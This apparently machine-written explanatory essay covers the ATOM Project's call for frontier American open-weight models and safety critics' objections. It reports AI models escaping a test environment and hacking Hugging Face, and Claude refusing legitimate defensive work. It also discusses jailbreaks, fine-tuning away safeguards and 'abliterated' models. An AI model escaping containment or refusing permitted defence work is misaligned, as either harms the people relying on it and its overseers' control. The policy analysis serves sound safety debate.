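# The ATOM Project and the debate over releasing frontier AI weights

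## What does the ATOM Project ask for, and why?

The ATOM Project (short for American Truly Open Models) is a campaign for the United States to build leading AI language models and release them openly. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, launched it on August 4, 2025. It consists of an essay, a website with charts, and a form where supporters can add their names. The project does not train models itself.

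How open a model is depends on which parts its developer releases. A language model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture for a Harvard course on AI safety, Lambert (2026) uses "open weights" for models whose weights anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lambert reserves "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code. These are also called "fully open" models, a term that is harder to confuse with "open weights". A closed model, such as Claude or GPT, stays on its developer's servers, and customers can use it only through the developer's service. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between these categories because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of their training data.

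Anyone who holds the weights can also change them through fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a released model to a new purpose. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch. Researchers and small companies want weights largely because they can fine-tune them, and safety critics worry about releasing weights in large part for the same reason.

### From "American DeepSeek" to ATOM

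At the launch, Lambert was a senior research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that builds the fully open Olmo models, but ran the campaign in a personal capacity. Lambert left Ai2 in 2026 and co-founded the nonprofit Trillium Labs that October. Trillium studies post-training, the stages of training that turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Lambert also advises Arcee, an American company that builds open models.

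The idea first appeared a month before the launch in *The American DeepSeek Project*, a post on Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. DeepSeek had shown that a company could release a permissively licensed model near the frontier, the highest capability anyone had reached. Lambert wanted a fully open American equivalent, at the scale of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, within two years. He estimated that it would cost roughly $100 million to $500 million, mostly for computing. He wrote that the goal was to have fully open models in 2027 that could do what the best models of 2025 did, rather than to release the best models of 2027.

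The August essay, Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, drops that limit. Lambert now wants, within 6 to 12 months, open models that "should be the best models in the world", along with smaller ones, down to sizes that run on a phone. The essay also softens the demand for full openness, treating the release of the training data, code and intermediate versions of the model as "the best outcome" rather than a condition. Of these two changes, made within a month, the first matters more for the safety debate, because a model at the frontier adds much more to what people can already do than one that trails it by two years.

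The ATOM Project's central request is for 10,000 or more leading GPUs, the chips that do the computing in AI training. Lambert presents this as the minimum for a lab that has to experiment and run large training jobs at the same time. Teams of fifty to a few hundred people would train the largest models, which would have 200 to 600 billion or more parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Slashdot's *Initiative Seeks AI Lab to Build 'American Truly Open Models' (ATOM)*, which reproduces part of a Washington Post report on the launch, gives Lambert's estimate that access to 10,000 such chips would cost at least $100 million. That estimate covers only the hardware. Lambert asks companies, philanthropies and federal agencies for the resources but does not say how much each should contribute.

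In August, the headline recommendation was "at least one lab" of this size. By late 2025, The ATOM Project's website had changed this to "multiple labs". The change is smaller than it looks because the original text already called for several clusters and centers further down. In both versions, Lambert opposes spreading the money thinly. Lambert considers the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that gives many researchers a small amount of computing power each, useful but unable to produce a leading model.

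The notable signatories listed on the ATOM Project's website include Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main site for distributing open models; the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Christopher Manning; the investor Bill Gurley; Ali Farhadi, then head of Ai2; and Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. The Washington Post named Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, among the early supporters, but the website's later list does not include Kwon. Some signatories have a stake in the outcome. Hugging Face hosts open models, Ai2 builds them, and another signatory directs applied research at Nvidia, which sells GPUs. The list is therefore better evidence of support within the open-model industry than of a neutral expert consensus, though having a stake doesn't make the signatories wrong.

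### The research argument

Lambert gives two independent reasons for the request. The first is that inventing new architectures or training methods requires models that people can take apart and modify, and most of the people who might have good ideas do not work at the few companies with the best models. Lambert argues that those companies spend most of their resources on the next model they have to ship, while the wider research community can work on ideas that pay off in two, five or ten years. The main historical example is the Transformer, the design underneath all the leading language models, which Google chose to publish.

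Lambert's recent example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and code. By 2025 academics were doing most of this research on Qwen because it was the strongest open option for those subjects.

Lambert recounts in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the Ai2 team coined that method's name in the 2024 paper on Tülu 3, a project in which the team started from Meta's Llama 3 base model and tried to beat Meta's own post-training of it. The team needed the weights of a strong model, and access through a chat service would not have been enough. But it did not need Meta's training data or have to train a frontier model itself. This history supports open weights fairly directly, but it is weaker evidence on whether the weights have to be the best in the world.

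Other research does need the training data. Researchers need it, and usually checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), to find out whether a model has memorized a test, which documents produced a behavior, or when in training a skill appeared. Fully open families such as EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's Olmo were built for this kind of work. Ai2 also argues that when a lab publishes its data, checkpoints and methods, other labs can skip expensive experiments whose lessons are already documented. Frontier models with open weights usually come without their training data, so they help very little here. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) surveyed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. More GPUs would not fix all of this. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*,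 names the mass reduction in openly available data as a crucial factor holding back truly open research.

A lot of useful work can also happen well below the frontier, and Lambert is the best source for this. In the farewell post on Interconnects, Lambert describes Ai2's work as influential "despite obviously being far from the frontier in performance", even compared with models of the same size, and recalls visiting a top university where many graduate students were building on Olmo. This is an anecdote from someone who helped build Olmo, but it is more credible than the usual testimonial because it weakens the case for the more ambitious half of ATOM's request.

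Lambert accepts that some research is possible only with vast computing resources. *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026) lists six questions that the open literature has neglected. Two of them plausibly need very large experiments at some point: how the gains from reinforcement learning grow with computing power, and how systems of many models scale. A university group could probably start on others with a mid-sized model, such as how training shapes a model's personality or how to control the amount of reasoning it does on a problem. Behaviors that appear only in the most capable systems are harder to study this way, because results from a small model may not carry over.

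In those cases, though, outsiders lack computing power as well as weights. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, told a Cornell audience that complete post-training at the frontier "is rapidly becoming less accessible due to resource requirements". A department may be able to run a model with 600 billion parameters and examine its internals, but it probably can't seriously retrain it. The researchers who would gain most from frontier weights are therefore those who already have a lot of hardware, unless someone pays for the computing too.

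Lambert's founding essay does not discuss controlled access as an alternative. A developer could let approved outsiders test a closed model, look at its internal activity, or even fine-tune it on the developer's own servers. This would be enough for most tests of behavior and some work on internals. But the company chooses who gets in, may limit what they can try, and can retire the model before anyone repeats the experiment. A researcher who wants to criticize that company, or to pursue an idea it finds uninteresting, is better off with downloaded weights. How much weight these drawbacks deserve depends on how dangerous the model is, which Lambert does not consider in his research argument. His argument is strong for fully open models of moderate size and for open weights reasonably close to the frontier. It is weaker for opening the frontier itself, and he does not estimate how much research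 fails to happen without that.

### The competitiveness argument

Second, Lambert argues that the builder of a widely used open technology gains attention, influence and market share, as happened with open-source software, and that these gains were going to China. This reason would hold even if Chinese models served researchers perfectly well. In July 2024, Llama 3 led the open models. A year later, Chinese organizations had built all ten of the top open models on LMArena, a ranking in which people vote between anonymous answers.

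Most of the evidence is about adoption and comes from Hugging Face. Lambert counted downloads and derivatives, the new models that people make by fine-tuning an existing one. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) extended the count to about 1,500 language models.

| Measure | August 2025, founding essay | Early 2026, Lambert and Brand |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads, US models | about 300 million | 723 million (March) |
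| Total downloads, Chinese models | about 300 million | 1.15 billion (March) |
| Qwen's share of new derivatives | above 40% | 69% (February) |
| Llama's share of new derivatives | 15%, down from nearly 50% in fall 2024 | 11% (February) |

The two columns rest on somewhat different sets of models, but the direction is clear enough. Lambert forecast in August that China would take the all-time lead, but in the fuller data Chinese models had already passed American ones in the last days of July 2025.

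Most of the Chinese lead comes from Alibaba. Its Qwen models account for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models. They also make up 69% of new derivatives, out of 70% for all Chinese models. Much of the lead comes from small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer were downloaded about as often as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three other Chinese labs combined.

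This data counts any request to Hugging Face for a model's files as a download. An automated software test that fetches the same small model every night adds to the count each time, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves it to a million customers may add only one. The count also misses downloads from cloud providers' own copies and from other sites. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these limits but say that every other usage measure they have supports the same conclusion. Download counts also can't show what people used a model for, or whether a better American one would have changed their choice. The share of downloads that goes to Chinese models depends on which models are counted. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, puts it at 41% of Hugging Face downloads, while Lambert and Brand's selected list puts it above half. By November 2026, Lambert (2026), in *How big is the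 open model economy today?*, was calling all the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

The bigger problem for ATOM's purposes is that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. The totals therefore mostly reflect which small models developers use by default, and are weak evidence of demand for the giant models for which ATOM wants 10,000 GPUs. Among models of 100 to 250 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American model, was the most downloaded by a wide margin.

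Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, fills part of this gap because it measures text processed rather than downloads. Among the ten most used open models each month, the Chinese share of use on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but this data supports Lambert's claim about large models better than the download totals do.

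### What the founding essay says about danger

The security worries Lambert raises in the founding essay are about Chinese models. Some American and allied users hesitate to adopt them for fear of backdoors (hidden flaws or behaviors that an attacker can trigger later) or insecure code in their output. Others object that the models censor answers. Lambert also compares the rush of cheap Chinese releases to the dumping of subsidized exports. All these concerns are about who made a model. An American developer that published its training data would ease several of them, since outsiders could check what the model was trained on.

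Lambert devotes one sentence to the risks of open models in general, welcoming the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan for its vision that the benefits of innovation and adoption "far outweigh the current measured risks". Lambert does not say which risks these are, who measured them, or whether the balance would hold for the much stronger models that the ATOM Project calls for. The essay does not discuss misuse by people who download a model, or the fact that a developer cannot take weights back after release.

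The July post on Interconnects had at least touched on the first of these. Lambert wrote that "we need new systems to mitigate misuse", that corporations alone should not control them, and that restricting AI to a select few would be harder than it has been with nuclear weapons because AI progress is much harder to monitor. On this view, society would do better to prepare for AI that is everywhere. The argument is short and incomplete, but it is about risk, and Lambert left it out of the August essay while raising the target to the best models in the world.

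## What do safety critics object to in releasing frontier weights?

Safety critics have written a lot about releasing the weights of frontier models, but their published work rarely names the ATOM Project or Lambert. The closest thing to a direct exchange is in the reader comments under a pre-launch post on Interconnects. One reader suggested that the market would reward American open models that balanced safeguards against performance. The person who replied, apparently Lambert, agreed that the US should lead on "norms around safety" but doubted that open weights need built-in safeguards if people only use huge models through large hosted systems. That condition is doubtful, because anyone who can rent enough GPUs can host the model without a filter.

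The most likely reason for the silence is that ATOM has asked for labs and computing power but has released nothing, while critics mostly react to particular models, bills and open letters. Their general objection is also older than ATOM. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2023, accepts that openness has served most software well but argues that the risks of releasing some future models could be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. That argument applies much more to ATOM's August goal than to its July plan.

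### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a closed model can use separate programs to screen users' questions and the model's answers for signs of misuse, such as work on biological weapons. It can close the accounts of users who keep trying. If someone finds a serious problem with the model, the company can patch or withdraw it.

All of this depends on the model running on the company's servers. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the screening program, has no account for the developer to close, and can keep the old copy after a patched one is published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b,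 which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

The only remaining safeguard is the developer's safety training, which fine-tuning can remove. Even fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. By contrast, the evidence on mass-casualty harm comes mostly from tests of what models can do rather than from incidents.

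The LessWrong post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026) extends the argument to loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people running them. Even if a careful lab keeps control of its own systems, many other people run open models, and some of them will add no controls.

Safeguards on closed models can also fail. Users get around refusals with prompts known as jailbreaks, and in some of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers removed safeguards through the developers' own fine-tuning services. But the developer of a closed model has a chance to notice the misuse and respond.

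### Why a later discovery matters

A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, as it could a closed release, so its decision has to remain sound for as long as anyone can run the model.

Tests before release measure what testers can get a model to do with the methods they have at the time. A year later, someone may fine-tune it more effectively, connect it to more powerful tools, or discover a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test. A developer therefore has to leave a safety margin for future discoveries, and there is no good way to know how large it should be.

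Holding a model back is easier to undo than releasing it, since the developer can still publish the weights later. But in the meantime, researchers and businesses go without the model, and it may be out of date by the time they get it. The danger of releasing it shrinks with time if defenders get stronger models and fix the weaknesses the old one could exploit. Irreversibility is therefore a much stronger objection to releasing a frontier model than to releasing one that trails the frontier by a year or two.

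In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and other companies that support openness signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". It argues that prohibition would still be the wrong response, because defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use.

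### The missing safeguards

Better technical safeguards could weaken both objections, but Casper and colleagues list 16 problems in building them that responsible developers can't yet solve reliably. The problems concern training data, tamper-resistant training methods, tests on deliberately tampered models, staged release, and ways to trace modified copies and their uses. The list is not a case for keeping weights closed, since the team, which includes researchers from Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute, values open models for research.

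Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks the most promising. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, and developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Some teams have greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology this way. One method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also threw out many harmless documents. Another team's filter was ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or for traits such as toxicity. Cybersecurity is especially hard to filter for because finding flaws takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to fix or exploit them. Researchers also don't know how far a model can piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless text.

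Training a model to resist tampering can achieve less. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering harder. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an October article in MIT Technology Review, mentions a recent preprint that found no current method withstands every kind of tampering. Making tampering harder would still stop some unskilled people from doing it themselves, but it helps less if one skilled person removes the safeguards and uploads the result for everyone else.

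### What Amodei and Mowshowitz want from the law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the industry letter on July 27, 2026, in a post that Anthropic published. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that Anthropic had become the most prominent company not to sign the letter. In the post, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes banning American companies from using Chinese ones. He argues that such a ban would do nothing about misuse because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

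Amodei wants governments to require that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

Amodei disagrees most with the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that in biology it will help attackers more. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defense would take years even in the best case.

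Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from rules that burden open competitors, though the proposed tests would cover its own models too. The proposal doesn't set a threshold for passing. If an open and a closed model have the same dangerous ability, the closed one might pass because its developer can monitor users, while the open one fails. Amodei says that testing should determine whether open models pose more risk, but someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

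Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes a blunter argument in *AI #179 Part 2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He discusses the complaint that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, could "kill open source". The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. Mowshowitz argues that no law can deal with catastrophic risk if it also lets anyone publish any open model, whatever officials conclude about it. Under such a law, the government could not prevent the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe.

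This is right if preventing release is the only way to deal with the danger. But a government could also intervene at a later step, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or paying people to fix vulnerable software. Mowshowitz expects such defenses to fail once models are advanced enough. He may well be right, but that is a forecast about defenses and doesn't follow from the logic of the law. The argument also doesn't establish how capable a model must be before its release is unsafe. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who takes advanced AI seriously can support openness up to some level of capability, and admits that open models have remained safe up to a higher level than he expected. Lambert doesn't ask for an unlimited exemption in his founding essay, but he doesn't name a limit there either.

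Mowshowitz also suggests giving researchers controlled access to the weights, which would address part of ATOM's research argument at lower risk. The weights could still leak, and he warns against repeating Meta's approach with the first Llama, which was to hand out download links.

Other safety-minded writers are less worried. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, is neutral about open weights. He puts the closed frontier about six months ahead and thinks open-weight AI would pose only a limited threat of takeover if the leading companies learned to align their systems. The LessWrong post quotes a stronger version of this view from Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario, who expects far more capable closed systems to catch a terrorist group that tries to use an open model. The post replies that this would take something close to global surveillance,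 which no country could set up alone, and that help with biological weapons is arriving first.

Much of this debate depends on what defenders can do with a lead of about six months. They can patch a lot of software in that time, but they can't prepare for a new pathogen if Amodei is right about biology.

### How much does one release add?

The most influential reply to the misuse argument, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already allow. If an open model explains something dangerous that is also on Wikipedia, the explanation alone is weak evidence about the effect of releasing the model.

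This corrected a mistake in an MIT study, which, as Stanford HAI recounts, had warned about the bioweapons information people could get from language models without comparing it with what they could find online. RAND and OpenAI then made the comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet. Princeton Engineering (2024), describing the evidence review behind the framework, reports "very little evidence" that open language models help bad actors more than closed ones or non-AI tools do.

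The question is still the right one, but those studies tested much weaker models. The LessWrong post cites tests from 2025 in which closed models beat virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work, and a January 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that described models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices develop bioweapons. In cybersecurity, Uren (2026) wrote on Lawfare in June that open-weight models had closed the gap with the frontier. That is a stronger claim than Alexander's estimate of a six-month gap, but on either account the 2024 results can't settle whether a frontier model is safe to release now.

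The baseline for judging a release also moves with each new model. If each open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release looks acceptable on its own, even though ten of them together could add a lot of risk.

A more immediate difficulty for ATOM is that marginal risk is a good defense of an American model that matches existing open ones but a poor defense of one that goes well beyond them. A developer that trails the field can point to equally capable models that people can already download. A developer that releases the best model in the world can compare it only with closed models or hired experts, which come with monitoring, high costs or both.

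### Do open models help defenders?

Florian Brand, Lambert's co-author on *The ATOM Report*, points to a case where safeguards on closed models hindered defense. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings, Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. The staff then used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model. In the podcast episode *Open models recap*, Brand calls it "a horrible state to be in" when American companies must fall back on weaker models to defend themselves.

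In the same conversation, Lambert mentions that Chinese labs jailbreak Claude and GPT to collect the models' reasoning for training. If so, closed models' safeguards sometimes stop honest users and fail to stop determined ones, which is a fair criticism of how companies run them. But companies could fix much of the Hugging Face problem by giving verified defenders a version with fewer refusals. And by Brand's own account, the open model that did the job was less capable than the closed ones, so the incident is good evidence for having capable open models but weaker evidence for releasing the most capable ones.

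Joshua Saxe, who started the team at Meta that tested the hacking abilities of frontier models, argues more broadly in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that defenders outnumber attackers and have far more GPUs. He says defenders also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before they ship it. In his view, skilled attackers have less to gain from AI because they can already get into almost any organization by traditional methods. He adds that AI tools for deceiving people had been available for years without revolutionizing attackers' operations.

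Most of this argument supports wide access to closed models, with monitoring and a fast response to abuse, which is what Saxe recommends. Saxe concedes that stronger American open-weight releases would give attackers "more capability in the shadows". The case for releasing them anyway rests on the danger of depending on Chinese models and on the belief that nobody can stop capabilities from spreading. Saxe also wrote on July 1, before the wave of vulnerability disclosures that led Lambert to ask on Interconnects in October whether he had been wrong about cyber risk. None of the argument applies to biology, where defenders can't ship a patch.

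Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, replied to Amodei on the blog antirez. Sanfilippo thinks that AI could cause human extinction but considers open models the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier lab while it tests a new model, as in the Hugging Face case. A closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one person with access and bad intentions could leak it. Open models come out after testing, and after similarly capable models have been available as a service for some time.

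The point about leaks is mainly a reason for better security, though it should worry anyone who relies on closed weights for safety. Closed weights might leak, but publishing them guarantees that anyone can get them. Sanfilippo's reassurance also depends on open models trailing closed ones, and ATOM's stated goal is to end that lag.

Sanfilippo suggests that developers could leave certain branches of science out of the training data for open models. Users could not easily supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, because a model can take in only so much text at once. The better results on filtering for biology are consistent with this suggestion, but the failure with gpt-oss shows that a developer would have to test whether its own filter had worked.

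### Releasing in stages

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab proposes a middle course that bases the decision to release weights on both the model and the conditions into which it would be released. The American company released its Inkling models with open weights the same year.

The developer first tests what harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people could use it for those tasks, and what happens once someone removes the safeguards. It then checks whether defenders are ready, for example whether organizations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress. Until the results are good enough, it gives limited access through a monitored service, lets customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers, or supplies it to vetted defenders. At each step it chooses the most open option that the evidence supports. Until it releases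 the weights, the developer can still screen users, exclude them or withdraw access, and defenders get time to work with the model before everyone has it.

The company ran its own tests on Inkling, gave four outside organizations early access, and fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous they could become. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It also says that finding no advance in dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient", because a model that is easier to adapt or use could still make existing dangers worse.

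Inkling was an easy case because it was not at the frontier. For a frontier model, the decision would depend much more on whether defenders are ready, but Thinking Machines Lab's proposal sets no threshold for readiness. In cybersecurity, a developer could at least count how many of the flaws its model finds have fixes that people have installed. Biology has no obvious measure that is as simple. Thinking Machines Lab also decides for itself when the evidence is good enough, and it has a commercial interest in models that people can customize.

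Other proposals take a similar approach. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly, and recommends tiers of release based on risk assessment. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some weights might in future go only to verified users. By contrast, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that the law should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. When the evidence is unclear, a developer would wait under staged release but could publish under the default rule.

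Z.ai provides a small example of a developer waiting to release weights. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the Chinese company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August to harden the model, because it had become better at finding security flaws than planned. The delay gave the rest of the world little time to prepare.

ATOM's recommendation covers labs and GPUs but sets no conditions for release. To meet the Thinking Machines standard, it would need to specify which test results would delay a release and who outside the lab would check them. The tests would have to include attempts to make the model as dangerous as possible through fine-tuning. Labs would also need money to host the model for researchers and defenders during a delay. ATOM could not enforce these conditions itself, since Lambert describes it on Interconnects as a "community movement" rather than an organization.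 The companies, philanthropies and agencies that pay for the GPUs could make these conditions part of their funding terms.

Full openness, which ATOM prefers, creates another problem if a lab publishes intermediate versions of a model, because users can start from one saved before safety training. Filtering the training data from the start would protect those versions too, so it suits ATOM better than safeguards added at the end.

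The hardest addition to the ATOM Project's plan would be accepting that a lab might finish the best open model in the world and then not release its weights for a year, or at all. Hosted access would keep part of the research benefit in the meantime, but it would do much less to get developers everywhere to build on American weights.

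## What does Nathan Lambert say about the risks of open models?

Lambert argued for openness as a safety measure in Interconnects' *Why I build open language models*, published in October 2024, ten months before ATOM. Outsiders can find flaws in software they are free to inspect, as they did that year with a backdoor in XZ, a widely used compression tool. Open models also let regulators examine them directly, without relying on whatever access the maker arranges. Lambert also writes that much of the passion for open models comes from a fear of repeating the mistakes of social networks, where the problem was negligent companies rather than bad actors. In the Harvard lecture two years later, Lambert still called for "more openness to foster safety and long-term innovation".

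All of this is about careless developers, and the essay has very little about people who download a model to do harm. Lambert writes that many of the risks experts expected from open models, including disinformation, phishing and threats to biosecurity, "have been disproven". In a footnote, he makes an exception for image generators, which he thinks carry clear risks and probably need narrow regulation.

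One reader objected in the comments that the paper Lambert cited had shown only that existing studies were too weak to prove the risks, and that it would take years to learn everything people could do with the models. The reader was right, and this matters because Lambert relies on the failure of past predictions again in 2026. The same reader defended Lambert's own work better than the essay does, arguing that once Meta had released Llama, releasing Ai2's Olmo gave bad actors almost nothing new but helped researchers a great deal. This marginal-risk argument fits Olmo, which trailed Llama.

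### The Mythos post

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Some commentators concluded that an open-weight model of the same strength would be a disaster. Lambert replied that week on Interconnects with *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*.

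Lambert's post begins by noting that people called open weights extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and that "both of these waves came and went". This history is a fair reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster. But it is weak evidence about Mythos, because the earlier fears were about abilities the models might turn out to have, and Anthropic was reporting one it had already seen. Lambert partly accepts this, calling the GPT-4 worries more hypothetical and the danger to digital infrastructure "far more tangible".

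Lambert puts the gap between open and closed models at 6 to 18 months and calls it "a total blessing", since it leaves time to monitor the frontier while a useful open ecosystem survives behind it. But he also guesses that a model can learn most hacking skill by becoming very good at code, and he expects open models to stay fairly close to the frontier in coding because so much code is public. If so, the gap would be smallest for hacking, where the post's argument most depends on it.

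Later measurements give Lambert more support on that point but suggest that his range was too high. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's findings, gives an average lag of four months in general ability as of May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag of six to seven months for hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. None of these figures is close to 18 months. AISI values the gap for much the same reason as Lambert does, because it gives defenders who have the best closed models time to prepare.

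### Who could afford to run it?

Lambert also offers reassurance based on the hardware a large model would need. He estimates that running a model of 8 trillion parameters would take roughly 100 H100s, a type of Nvidia GPU, at about $10,000 a day. He warns readers not to treat this as a reference figure, but it is reasonably plausible. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 100 of them could just hold the weights, with no memory left to run the model. A more compressed copy would fit on about half as many. The price works out to about $4.17 per GPU per hour, which is believable for rented hardware.

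At $10,000 a day, renting the machines would be too expensive for a teenager and most hobbyists, but a government or a successful ransomware gang could afford it, especially since they could rent them for just a weekend, for $20,000. Lambert agrees that the best attackers would get better tools, but says "it won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

Even the teenager may not be shut out, because the estimate assumes that attackers run their own copies, and a hosting company can spread the cost of one copy over many customers. The show notes for *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast with Florian Brand, link to two services that sell access to "abliterated" models, meaning models with their refusals removed. A customer needs an account and a little money, but no GPUs.

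Lambert's assumption about size also held up poorly. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Z.ai released four months later, was close to Mythos Preview in hacking ability. It has 753 billion parameters, according to Z.ai's model card, less than a tenth of Lambert's figure. By his ratio, it would need about ten H100s and cost around $1,000 a day.

In the post, Lambert concedes "a chance that cybersecurity abuse is a red line" that would make releasing open-weight text models above some capability "morally grey". This concession goes well beyond anything in ATOM's founding essay, but he doesn't say where the line is, and he thinks it is too soon to stop progress in open models.

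### Welcoming a lag while asking for the best

In its August 2025 essay, ATOM asks for open models that are the best in the world. Such models would eliminate the gap, so it is hard to ask for them and also call the gap a blessing.

Lambert's response to the risks rests mostly on a forecast. He told Turing Post, an AI publication, that open models will never catch up with closed ones and that it is wrong to frame the two as rivals in a race. He thinks open models are worth building as an "engine" for the next ten years of research, in directions that companies don't pursue. One reason they stay behind is that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build them, he wrote in a March 2026 essay, *What comes next with open models*. He added that most of the work comes from "hope, principle, or generosity". In the Mythos post, he likewise says the open ecosystem should accept that its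 best models will fall further behind.

If a shortage of funds keeps open models behind the frontier, ATOM can aim for the frontier without any danger of reaching it, and "best in the world" means something closer to "best open model in the world". But the safety margin then depends on a shortage that ATOM is trying to fix, and nobody decides how far behind an open model ought to be.

Lambert gives a better answer in *Lessons from the hacks* (2026), written in August after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He asks for more "near-frontier" open models and says we are lucky that they are only three to nine months behind, since outsiders can still learn something about the frontier from them. Together with the April post, this forms a coherent position that the gap should be long enough for defenders to prepare and short enough for researchers to keep up. This target differs from the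 one in ATOM's essay, and adopting it would improve the campaign.

In that August post, the gloomiest of the series, Lambert describes the AI industry as "wildly, collectively unprepared" for the next one to two years. He grants that releasing weights is a "one-way door" and expects attackers to be able to train deliberately misaligned models within three to six months or somewhat longer. But the hacks made him trust the frontier labs less, because some intrusions had gone unnoticed at OpenAI for weeks, and so left him more convinced that open models are needed. He argues that the spread of hacking ability is a matter of "when not if", and that trying to block it would only delay the inevitable while weakening the motive to prepare. He may be right about the motive, but his dismissal of delay is hard to reconcile with his view in April, when he valued the gap because it was a delay.

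### GLM-5.3 arrives

Five days after that post, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. Even so, the model card says that this ability grew "faster than we expected". Z.ai gave selected security partners access before releasing the weights. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from post-training. The size of a training run may therefore not be enough to predict whether an open model will be dangerous.

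In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 matched frontier closed models at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5%, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests exploitation, it scored 54.4, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4 but below the 78.0 scored by the best model in the comparison.

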